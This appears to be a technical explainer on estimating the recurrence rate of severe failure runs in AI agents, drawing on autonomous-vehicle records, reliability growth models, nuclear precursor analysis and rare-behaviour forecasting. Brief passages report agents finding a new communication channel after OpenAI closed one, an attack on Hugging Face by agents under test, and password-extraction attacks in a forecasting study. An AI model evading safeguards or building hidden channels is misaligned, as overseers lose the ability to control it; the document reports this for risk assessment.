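Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a media-based record with a much more complete one. California requires companies that test the cars to report collisions within ten days, with penalties for not complying. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports month by month with vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. They report 85 shared months, from January 2019 to February 2025, although those dates span only 74.

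The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. Delayed reports don't explain the weak correlation, because shifting one record by up to six months in either direction raised it to no more than 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

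Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month of both records into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on that record's level and trend. The two records had the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That is a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Both results need some caution. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurs in the state's record. The two records could therefore agree in at most 39 months, so kappa was bound to be low. They agreed in 13 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

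A low correlation is also partly unavoidable when one record is so sparse. If collisions averaged nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and a database recorded a random 7% of them, the correlation would be only about 0.4. The actual figure is clearly lower, so sparse recording is probably not the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that the records cover different events. The database includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, neither of which belongs in the state's reports. The low numbers are therefore weaker evidence than they appear about the share of Californian collisions that reached the news.

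The last comparison used an algorithm that looks for lasting changes in the level of each record. It found five in the state's reports and three in the database, and two of the dates matched exactly. If the dates had been random, two or more exact matches would have occurred only about 1% of the time, so the database contained some useful information. But it missed three of the five changes and showed one that wasn't in the state's reports.

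Media attention can make incidents seem to rise when they are falling, as one of the missed changes shows. In October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In the database, vehicle incidents rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. The rise was well within chance variation, but an analyst with only the database would have had no sign that collisions had fallen.

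### Adding expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no statistical model can recover the true pattern from the database alone, and that a panel of experts should interpret it. They argue that experts know where companies operate, can exclude irrelevant cases and can read the reports behind the counts. This seems right but incomplete. Someone who knew that Cruise had stopped driving, for example, would not mistake a burst of articles for a burst of collisions.

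To demonstrate the idea, they set aside the Tesla incidents and read the remaining reports for signs that companies had started or stopped operating. They picked out three events, namely Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 and the Cruise accident of October 2023. The first was before the period of comparison. The other two can be checked against the changes in the state's reports:

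| Change in the state's reports | Found by the algorithm in the database | Nearest event found by reading |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | No | None close |
| February 2021 | Yes | None close |
| December 2021 | No | June 2022, six months later |
| August 2023 | No | October 2023, two months later |
| November 2024 | Yes | None close |

If a difference of up to three months counts as a match, Abraham and colleagues found one of the five changes by reading the reports, and the algorithm found two. The change they found by reading was an important one that the algorithm had missed, so the two methods together found three. They say that their reading identified two of the most important changes, but that is true only if a six-month difference counts as a match.

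The researchers who analysed the state's data also picked the events, and they already knew the outcome, so this was not a fair test of expert judgement. A better test would ask a separate panel of experts who had not seen the mandatory reports to write down the dates of any changes, and then compare their answers with those reports.

Abraham and colleagues' reasoning also depends on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in the number of incidents mostly come from changes in the miles driven. An analyst who assumed the same about an AI agent would attribute a sudden increase in failures to heavier use. If a bad release was the cause, the analyst would miss the kind of run that the operator needed to find.

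## Allowing for growing use and new model versions

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and blame the system for an increase that comes from heavier use. In the version of the invented queue with a 30% repeat probability, runs of at least ten failures occur 2.76 times per 10 million tasks. If use stays at a million tasks a month, the expected number of such runs in 12 months is about 3.3. If use grows by 12% a month from the same starting point, the queue handles 24.1 million tasks in the year and the expected number is about 6.7, even though the agent hasn't changed.

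The return period stays at 3.6 million tasks all year, but in calendar time it would fall from 3.6 months at the start of that year to about one month by the end. A calendar figure published in January would therefore be more than three times the correct value by December.

### Estimating the rate before the count

The analyst should therefore estimate a rate per unit of exposure first, then multiply it by the exposure expected in the period of interest. If $N_i$ is the number of severe runs in month *i* and $m_i$ is the number of tasks, the simplest model is

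$$N_i \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda m_i), \qquad \hat\lambda = \frac{\sum N_i}{\sum m_i} .$$

Statistical software usually does this by adding $\log m_i$ to the equation for the logarithm of the expected count, with a coefficient fixed at one. (The term to look for in the manual is *offset*.)

The result depends on the forecast of use as much as on the rate. If use grows by 8% a month instead of 12%, the queue's expected number of runs falls to 5.2, and if it grows by 16%, the number rises to 8.5. A report should give the rate and the forecast of use separately, so readers can recalculate the result if use turns out differently. The calculation also assumes that new tasks resemble old ones. If growth comes from a new group of customers with harder requests, the old rate doesn't apply to them.

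Counting by calendar year can mislead even when use is constant. As Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, explain, hydrologists work with two different intervals. One is the average gap between events, *A*. The other is the average wait, *T*, for a year with at least one event. For a Poisson process with a constant rate, and with both in years,

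$$\frac{1}{T} = 1 - e^{-1/A} .$$

For the queue at constant use, *A* is 3.6 months but *T* is 12.5 months, because 96% of years contain at least one run and *T* does not depend on how many more occur in the same year. The two differ by only about half a year for runs rarer than once a decade, so the difference matters mainly for runs that recur every few years or more often.

### Rates that change over time

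In a *non-homogeneous Poisson process*, the rate can vary. If λ(*t*) is the rate per task at time *t* and *m*(*t*) is the number of tasks per month, the expected number of severe runs between now and time *H* is

$$M = \int_0^H \lambda(t)\,m(t)\,dt,$$

and the chance of none is $e^{-M}$. The growing queue is the case where λ is constant and *m* rises.

Under this model, the average wait for the next run depends on when the wait starts. In the growing queue, it is 2.9 months from the start of the first year and 0.9 months from the start of the second. *Modelling the clustering of extreme events for short-term risk assessment* (2019) calls the return period "not a particularly helpful measure of risk" for floods when conditions are changing, but considers the probability for a given year still useful. A single monthly probability would also go out of date as the queue grows, so the operator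 could publish the expected number of severe runs for each of the next four quarters.

The rate per task can change too. *Reliability growth* is a fall in the failure rate as engineers find and repair faults. Suppose repairs cut the queue's rate of runs of ten by 10% each month while use grows by 12%. The two changes almost cancel, and the operator should expect about 3.5 runs in the year, spread evenly. A chart of runs per month would show no progress, and the support team would have as many runs to deal with as before, even though the rate per task in the last month is less than a third of the rate in the first.

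Software engineers have more than a hundred models of reliability growth. In a well-known one by Goel and Okumoto, the expected number of failures by time *t* is

$$K\,(1-e^{-bt}),$$

where *K* is the number that will ever occur and *b* sets how quickly they appear. The model assumes that the software starts with a fixed stock of faults, that engineers remove each one as soon as it causes a failure, and that they never introduce another. An analyst who fitted it to an agent's severe runs would predict that they eventually stop, however much people use the agent.

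Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, rejects the assumption of a fixed stock of faults for software that is updated daily or weekly, because developers keep adding faults while removing others. Yim studied seven years of outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. Outages became much less frequent after about 40 months, but they also increased or stayed level in some periods. The argument is more convincing than the statistical test behind it. Yim concludes that models with a single parameter are too simple, but the test did not reject even a uniform distribution for the weekly or monthly data. Yim's figures also show each month's share of all outages, not outages per request, so if use of the services grew, their reliability improved more than the figures suggest.

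A growth model also gives little assurance about the next release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that these models describe an overall trend, within which reliability can sometimes fall, and concludes that each new version of a self-driving car's software still needs some road testing.

### Disengagements in California

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, looked for reliability growth in California's records of self-driving test cars. (A journal published the work in 2022, with Min as first author.) They used a non-homogeneous Poisson process in which each car's rate of disengagements is its mileage multiplied by a rate per mile that can change over time. Because mileage was recorded by month, they assumed each car drove the same distance every day of the month. They fitted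 three standard growth curves and a more flexible one.

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. They fitted a constant percentage change per month to each company's record.

| Company | Events | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end (Hong and colleagues) | Monthly change in rate (Pan and colleagues) | 95% range, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
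| Waymo | 224 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.6, constant | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

The correction in the last column matters most for Waymo. Its slope is −0.021 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.011 under a plain Poisson model, so the improvement is nearly two standard errors from zero. But Waymo's monthly counts varied 2.03 times as much as that model predicts, which can be a sign of dependence between failures. Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which gives 0.016. The slope is then only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the improvement is no longer distinguishable from chance. The corrected range for the change in the rate over the two years runs from a 70% fall to a 27% rise.

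Pony AI's counts were even more variable, with a ratio of 2.99, but its decline was steep enough to remain clear after the correction. However, Hong and colleagues report that all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars with very low mileage. The starting rate of 10 per 1,000 miles, and perhaps much of the apparent improvement, therefore depends on those two cars.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars had more disengagements than others after allowing for mileage, and found little sign that they did. This is weak evidence that the cars had similar rates, since the four companies' 482 cars averaged only about one disengagement each.

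These old field data show how to use a method, but they are not evidence about current vehicles, and even at the time they were of little use for judging crashes. A nervous test driver can cause a disengagement when nothing is wrong, and a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over. A falling disengagement rate could therefore result from better software or more relaxed drivers.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has now dropped the measure. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies will instead report takeovers that follow a malfunction serious enough to stop the system from driving reliably. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that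 the rules, adopted in April, also cover immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. These counts should be more useful, but analysts can't join them to the old series because the definition has changed.

The old series also left out cars operating under deployment permits, because the California DMV did not require disengagement reports for them. When a company moved cars from testing into regular service, the series no longer included their disengagements or their miles.

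### An exposure unit for an agent

Miles are a natural unit of exposure for cars, but for an agent the analyst has to choose between tasks, tool calls and hours of work. The best unit is the one that makes the number of severe runs proportional to exposure. Which unit does this depends on what causes the runs.

Tasks are a sensible default unit of use when runs come from errors in memory or from difficult requests, and they are the easiest unit to relate to customers. Tool calls suit runs that begin with a faulty tool, but they can make a new version look better than it is. If the new version makes three times as many calls per task and customers experience as many severe runs per task as before, its rate per call falls by two-thirds.

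For outages that arrive regardless of workload, a rate per hour is better than a rate per task. Suppose a supplier fails for 25 minutes once a month. Each outage causes about 580 failures at a million tasks a month, and about 1,160 at two million. If a severe run means at least 1,000 failures, doubling the workload raises the number of severe runs from none to one a month. A rate per task estimated before the growth would have predicted none. The analyst should forecast the number of outages from elapsed time and the number of failures in each from the workload.

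We can test for proportionality by estimating the coefficient of $\log m_i$ instead of fixing it at one. This requires a log in which use went up and down. If use grows by a steady 12% a month, $\log m_i$ is a straight line in time, and no analysis of the counts can separate the effect of heavier use from a trend in reliability.

Some runs of failures depend more on how often the operator changes the system than on how much people use it. In the last three years of Yim's data, engineers attributed 18.6% of outages to experiments and 9.0% to migrations. An operator who plans to release new versions twice as often should probably expect more such outages, even if the number of tasks doesn't grow.

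### Old versions and new ones

A *changepoint* is a time when the rate changes abruptly, for example because the operator replaced the model. Suppose an old version of an agent had 12 severe runs in 40 million tasks, and its replacement has had three in 5 million. The rates are 3.0 and 6.0 runs per 10 million tasks. If both versions had the same underlying rate, the new one would have three or more of the 15 runs 23% of the time. The log therefore doesn't show that the new version is worse, but three runs are far too few to show that it is as good.

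That calculation works because the analyst knew the release date in advance. An analyst who tries every date in the log and keeps the one with the largest difference will often find a changepoint that looks convincing but arose by chance. It is better to list the releases before looking for changes and, if the date is unknown, to use a test that accounts for having searched many dates.

The list may be long. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence may no longer be valid after a change to the model, prompt, policy, tools or workflow. For agents that modify themselves, they would treat every change the agent keeps as a repair with its own version number. An agent that revises its own instructions every night would then have a new version each day, and each version would have almost no severe runs.

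If the analyst discards the old version's data, only three runs remain. Combining everything gives 3.3 runs per 10 million tasks, but this assumes that the old system, which supplied most of the data, still exists. *Partial pooling* is a compromise in which versions differ but have something in common. Suppose that the rates of different versions follow a gamma distribution with mean μ and standard deviation μ/√κ. For a version with *n* runs in *m* tasks, the estimated rate is

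$$\frac{\kappa + n}{\kappa/\mu + m} .$$

Let μ be the old version's rate, and suppose that rates typically differ from the average by half its value, so κ is 4. The old record then counts as four runs in 13.3 million tasks instead of 12 in 40 million, and the new version's estimated rate is 3.8 per 10 million tasks. As the new version handles more work, its own record has more influence on the estimate. If it continued to have six runs per 10 million tasks, the estimate would reach 5.4 per 10 million after 50 million tasks.

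The choice of κ matters while data are scarce. If versions typically differ by a third of the average, the estimate is 3.4, and if they differ by as much as the average itself, it is 4.8. An operator with a dozen past releases can estimate κ from them. With only one past release it is a guess, and the report should show several values. (A full analysis would also allow for the error in μ, which here comes from only 12 runs.)

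Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also object to either keeping or discarding all earlier evidence. They consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios. From these beliefs, they calculate the minimum confidence the assessor can have that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, this minimum is 84.4% with no winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios are equivalent to about 120 summer ones.

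That exchange rate applies only to the beliefs in the example, where the season changes while the software stays the same. A new model can easily be worse than the old one at some tasks, so an operator would need good evidence to start with 90% confidence that it isn't.

Yim's outage forecasts can help in deciding how much old data to keep. Over six years, predicting each month's outages from the average of the previous six months gave an error 18% smaller than using the previous month's count alone. A large forecasting model reduced the error by only another 1.3%, and in the last two years, when outages were steadier, it did worse than a simple average. Severe runs are much rarer than these outages, so an average of them would need to cover a longer period, which is likely to include more model versions.

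An operator can also limit the damage while evidence about a new version is scarce. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys a vehicle in stages, so that early stages carry little risk and safe operation provides evidence for later ones. If the queue's operator gave a new version a tenth of the tasks for a month, the version would handle 100,000 tasks, far too few to expect a run of ten failures. But about 2,000 of them would fail, enough to estimate the repeat probability with a standard error of one percentage point. If the Markov chain still describes the new version, the operator could then estimate its rate of runs of ten with a standard error of about 30% of the estimate.

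## Estimating when few or no severe runs have been logged

If a new version of an agent works for months without a severe run, dividing the number of severe runs by the number of tasks gives a rate of zero. The true rate is almost certainly higher. The log can still provide an upper limit for it, and other evidence can sometimes narrow the range.

### What the count alone supports

Suppose a new version has handled 5 million tasks with no severe run. If severe runs follow a Poisson process with a rate of λ per task, the chance of no run in *m* tasks is $e^{-\lambda m}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

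$$\lambda_{\text{upper}} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m} = \frac{3}{5{,}000{,}000},$$

or 6 per 10 million tasks. Statisticians know this as the *rule of three*. For the invented queue, which handles a million tasks a month, five clean months can't rule out a severe run every seven weeks.

Shorter trials give even weaker bounds. If a new version handles 100,000 tasks in a staged release without a severe run, the upper bound on the rate of severe runs is one per 33,000 tasks, or one a day at the queue's full workload. To show with 95% confidence that severe runs occur less than once per 100 million tasks, the queue would have to handle 300 million tasks without one, which would take 25 years.

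The bound applies to independent episodes. If severe runs come in clusters of 2.5 on average, the bound after 5 million clean tasks is 6 clusters per 10 million tasks, or 15 runs. The bound also covers only runs that the log would have recorded, so it doubles if the log misses half of all severe episodes.

Now suppose the operator has logged one severe run in 12 months. The exact 95% Poisson interval leaves out rates that make a count this high, or this low, too unlikely. The lower limit *L* is the yearly rate at which one or more runs would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit *U* is the rate at which one or none would:

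$$1-e^{-L} = 0.025, \qquad (1+U)\,e^{-U} = 0.025 .$$

The solutions are 0.025 and 5.57 runs a year, so the interval is from once in about 40 years to once in about two months. The usual approximation, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, would give a negative lower limit.

| Severe runs in 12 months | Simple estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every 12 months | 40 years to 2.2 months |
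| 3 | Every 4 months | 19 months to 1.4 months |
| 10 | Every 5 weeks | 11 weeks to 20 days |
| 20 | Every 18 days | 30 days to 12 days |

These intervals assume that the analyst chose the period in advance. If the first severe run prompted the study and the log ends with that run, the upper limit is 3.7 a year instead of 5.6.

### How much a prior matters

A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the rate before seeing the log. Analysts often use a gamma distribution because it acts like extra data. If the prior is worth *a* runs in *b* tasks and the log has *n* runs in *m* tasks, the average of the updated distribution is

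$$\frac{a+n}{b+m} .$$

Partial pooling uses the same formula, with earlier versions supplying the prior. When the log has many severe runs, reasonable priors usually give similar answers. With none or one in 5 million tasks, they don't:

| Prior | Worth | Estimate with no run logged | Estimate with one run logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 run in no tasks | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Jeffreys | Half a run in no tasks | 1.0 | 3.0 |
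| Old version's record | 4 runs in 13.3 million tasks | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Operator's guess | 1 run in 100 million tasks | 0.095 | 0.19 |

The estimates are in severe runs per 10 million tasks. A flat prior treats every rate as equally plausible, and the Jeffreys prior is a standard choice intended to be neutral. The third row uses the discounted record from the partial-pooling example.

With no severe runs logged, the highest estimate is 23 times the lowest. Before anyone looked at the log, the operator guessed a rate of 0.10 per 10 million tasks, and 5 million tasks without a severe run lowered the estimate only to 0.095. The operator's prior counts as much as 100 million tasks of data, even though its standard deviation is as large as its mean. If the new version later had 30 severe runs in 50 million tasks, a rate of 6 per 10 million, the estimate would still be only 2.1.

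Reading the rule of three as a probability requires assuming the flat prior. Under that prior, there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 6 per 10 million tasks, but under the operator's guess, the 95% limit is 0.29 per 10 million. An analyst should therefore state how many runs and tasks the prior is equivalent to, and give the result for at least one other prior.

### Extending the pattern of shorter runs

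Shorter runs are much more common than severe ones, and they can show how quickly runs die out. Let $c_j$ be the share of runs with at least *j* failures that continue to *j* + 1, and let $R_j$ be the rate of runs with at least *j* failures. Then

$$R_k = R_j \times c_j \times c_{j+1} \times \cdots \times c_{k-1} .$$

In the version of the queue with a 30% repeat probability, 5 million tasks contain about 1,890 runs of at least four failures but only 1.4 runs of at least ten on average, with a 25% chance of none. An analyst who sees that 30% of runs continue after the fourth failure, and again after the fifth and sixth, can assume that the same rate holds up to the tenth. The estimated number of runs of at least ten is then $1{,}890 \times 0.3^6$, or 1.4, even if the log contains none.

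Starting from runs of four gives a standard error of about 18%. Runs of seven are closer to the ones that matter, but the log has only about 51 of them, and starting from them raises the standard error to more than 50%.

Starting too low can also give a wrong answer. In the queue with easy and hard periods, the share of runs that continue levels off only at the third failure, at 21%, so the analyst should start there.

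The method fails when a mechanism appears only in long runs. Suppose that in the queue with a 30% repeat probability, a payment supplier blocks the agent's account after 12 failures in a row. Every later task then fails until somebody gets the account unblocked, about 1,000 tasks later. Runs reach 12 failures once per 40 million tasks, so a log of 5 million tasks has an 88% chance of containing no such run. In that case, every run in the log fits the 30% pattern. An analyst who extended that pattern would predict a run of 50 failures about once in 3 × 10²⁷ tasks, but such runs actually occur once in 40 million tasks, or once in 40 months.

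No test on that log could reveal the problem, because the log contains no data on what happens after the twelfth failure. The rule of three still holds because it doesn't depend on how runs grow. Its bound of 6 per 10 million tasks is 24 times the true rate, but still much better than the extrapolated estimate. An analyst should extend the pattern only a few failures past the longest logged run, and should ask the engineers about account limits, retry limits and anything else that changes after repeated failures. Outages need a separate estimate because they don't grow out of short runs.

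### Accident precursors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to judge the risk of severe damage to a reactor core, an accident too rare for its frequency to be estimated by counting past cases. In 1978 an expert review recommended studying partial accidents, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program the next year, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC describes precursors as the events most likely to have led to severe core damage "if additional failures had occurred".

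NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators report safety events, and reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts use a risk model of that plant. They treat the failures that happened as certain, leave the other safeguards with their usual chances of failing, and calculate the chance of core damage. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* describes how *event trees*, diagrams that branch according to whether each safeguard works, show the ways the partial accident could have continued. An event generally counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the chance is at least one in a thousand.

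The Catawba 2 reactor lost outside power in 1996 while an emergency generator was unavailable. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. Adding up such probabilities for the incidents in a period gives an expected number of accidents, even if none happened.

The total risk can depend on very few events. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which made up about 65% of the total risk. The number of precursors is therefore a poor substitute for the total risk. In 2024 NRC counted a loss of outside power at South Texas 1 as a precursor, with a 4 in a million chance of core damage. It did not count a transformer fire at Waterford with a 6 in a million chance, because the threshold for events that shut down a reactor varies by plant and Waterford's was 18 in a million.

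Partial accidents can also go unreported, because operators don't usually have to report a failure in one set of equipment when duplicate sets remain. Analysts look for overlapping failures in other reports, but they go back no more than a year.

### A precursor analysis for an agent

Suppose the operator of the invented queue installs three safeguards. Software pauses the agent after ten failures in a row, an hourly alarm alerts the staff, and a spending limit stops all refunds for the day. When needed, the pause software fails one time in 100, and the alarm and the spending limit each fail one time in ten. A run is severe if it gets past all three. In one year, 43 runs reach ten failures and none becomes severe:

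| Safeguards in service | Runs of ten | Chance that each becomes severe | Expected severe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.004 |
| Alarm and spending limit | 2 | 1 in 100 | 0.02 |
| Spending limit only | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |

The total is 0.124 severe runs a year, or about one every eight years. The rule of three would give only an upper bound of three a year. But a single run accounts for 81% of the total, and without it the estimate would be one severe run in 42 years. So although the log contains no severe runs, the estimate is not much better than one based on a single severe run.

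The method needs a log that includes runs that a safeguard stopped and shows which safeguards were in service at the time. Many operators may not keep such records. If a generator fails its monthly test, NRC's analysts may conclude that it had been broken since the last successful test, and then check what else was out of service during that month. An operator who finds a broken alarm should likewise assume, unless evidence shows otherwise, that it was broken for every run since its last test.

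The operator also has to know how often each safeguard fails. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 300 drills without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the pause software fails less than one time in 100. The safeguards may also fail together. If the alarm is out half the times the pause software fails, perhaps because the same update broke both, the 40 ordinary runs contribute 0.02 expected severe runs instead of 0.004.

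Unlike a reactor, an AI agent may find a way around a safeguard. In 2026, OpenAI closed the channel its agents had been using to communicate, and the agents found another. A failure rate measured in drills could be much too low for an agent that behaves like this.

Pooling records would help with the shortage of precursors. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that the nuclear programme's main aim was to estimate the risk from all operating plants together, rather than from each plant separately. Companies that use the same agent could similarly combine their records, provided they agree on what counts as a precursor and use similar safeguards.

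### Forecasts from model tests

Developers can also look for rare failures before release. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts by estimating the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test query. These probabilities can be informative even if every answer in the test is harmless, because a query with a one in 1,000 chance of failure is more worrying than one with a one in a billion chance.

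The method then extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the failure probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, it assumes that

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-s}$$

for large *n*, with *C* and *s* estimated from the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then have an exponent of about 1.8, which is a failure probability of 1.7%. (These figures are invented.)

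The researchers extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across their tests of worst-query risk for specific harmful answers, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, an assumption adversaries can easily break by changing their approach.

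Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* shows this in a game where users try to extract a password from a model. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A forecast based on a test without these attacks describes only the ordinary prompts, and the worst case in deployment can be far above it.

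The same paper also found underestimates with real prompts, which were messages to chatbots that had been marked as toxic. Its forecast of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested. The paper proposes training the model to make its risks easier to extrapolate, which reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold in the password game. However, this training can make a model less safe. In one version without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

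Neither paper estimates how often runs occur, because both score each input separately. To get the chance of at least one failure among *n* queries, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the failure probability of query *i*. The order of the queries makes no difference to this result. Take ten consecutive tasks that each have a 50% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 1,024. If they all depend on one file that has a 50% chance of being corrupt, it is 50%. The ten individual forecasts would be the same in both cases.

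### When counting beats extrapolation

Extrapolation can require far fewer samples than waiting for more events. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, compared how many samples different methods need to estimate a small probability *p* to within 10%, with 95% confidence. Counting needs a number of samples proportional to 1/*p*. If the analyst knows that the data follow an exponential distribution, the number grows far more slowly, with the square of log(1/*p*).

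Heavy tails can eliminate the saving in samples. When the data followed a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for severe runs, a common method of fitting it needed more samples than counting did for probabilities of about one in a million or higher. With another heavy-tailed distribution, fitting the data above a threshold still did not estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% after more than a billion samples, at any threshold tested.

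Choosing the wrong distribution can be worse than having a noisy fit. In another example by Ahn and colleagues, the data had a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A normal distribution gave a probability of about 4 in a million for values above 16.3, while a generalised Pareto fit to the same data gave a probability about 1,000 times higher.

An operator with few severe runs can't simply count them instead. By the usual approximation, accuracy of 10% requires about 400 events. If the queue has one severe run per 100 million tasks, collecting that many would take more than 3,000 years. Ahn and colleagues also assumed independent samples and tested a demanding standard of accuracy. A forecast within a factor of ten, as most in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* were, might still help an operator decide whether to add a safeguard. But the results from Ahn and colleagues are a good reason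 not to report such a forecast as if it were accurate to 10%.

### Making failures more common in tests

*Importance sampling* avoids some of this extrapolation by making failures more common in a test and then correcting for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer the alteration made 100 times more likely therefore counts as one hundredth of an answer.

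The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. Such low probabilities matter because judging a model by one answer per request can be very misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers to each, it had complied at least once with 74%.

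Angell and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm the much smaller probabilities they also report, such as 5 in a trillion. They could predict the worst risk among unseen requests, but they used 30% of a collection to predict the other 70%, a far shorter extrapolation than from a test to a deployment. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a program that can recognise harmful answers.

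Angell and colleagues tested only single requests, but they give a formula for longer conversations that could apply to runs. In it, they multiply the weights from every turn and judge the conversation as a whole, with a simulated user supplying the replies. In the invented queue, where the repeat probability is 30%, about one run in 51,000 reaches ten failures. Ordinary simulation would take about 5 million runs to estimate that chance with a relative standard error of 10%. If the analyst raised the repeat probability to 90% in the simulation, ten failures would occur in 39% of runs, each with a weight of $(0.3/0.9)^9$, or 1 in 19,683. The same accuracy would then take about 160 runs.

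A real agent would be much harder to simulate. In the example every run of ten has the same weight, but with a language model the weights would differ between conversations, and multiplying them over many turns could let a few conversations dominate the estimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* also warns that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from agents that OpenAI was testing. A simulation also includes only the mechanisms someone has built into it. If the simulated payment supplier never blocks the agent's account, the test will miss the thousand failures that follow the twelfth.

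## Testing an estimate and stating its uncertainty

An operator has to combine several of the methods described so far to publish one figure for how often severe runs recur, and a small error at one step can become a large one by the end. In this further example from the invented queue, a severe run is ten or more failures with no success between them.

### From the log to an estimate

The log covers a year, during which one version of the agent handled 12 million tasks. It records 216,000 failures, a rate of 1.8%. After 58,320 of those failures (27%), the next task was also logged as a failure. Putting these figures directly into the Markov formula gives a run of ten failures about once every 10 months.

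Auditors then grade 7,000 tasks chosen at random. They find 140 failures, of which 126 are already in the log, so the recording probability is about 90%. Dividing by 0.9 raises the failure rate to 2% and the repeat probability to 30%, and the formula now gives

$$10^6 \times 0.02 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^9 \approx 0.276 \text{ runs a month},$$

or one every 3.6 months.

The audit covered only 140 failures, so the recording probability could plausibly be between 85% and 95%. The return period is 2.1 months at 85% and 6.1 months at 95%. The range is wide because the ninth power in the formula magnifies any error in the audit.

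Random variation in the log adds much less uncertainty than the audit does. If the Markov chain is the right model, a year's log gives the return period with a standard error of about 3%. Another year of log data would hardly narrow the range, but quadrupling the audit to 28,000 tasks would narrow it to between 2.8 and 4.7 months.

### Resampling whole days

The 3% is only as accurate as the Markov chain model behind it. The *bootstrap* measures random variation with fewer assumptions. The analyst draws pieces of the log at random, with replacement, until they add up to a log of the original size, then recalculates the estimate. The analyst repeats this a thousand times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

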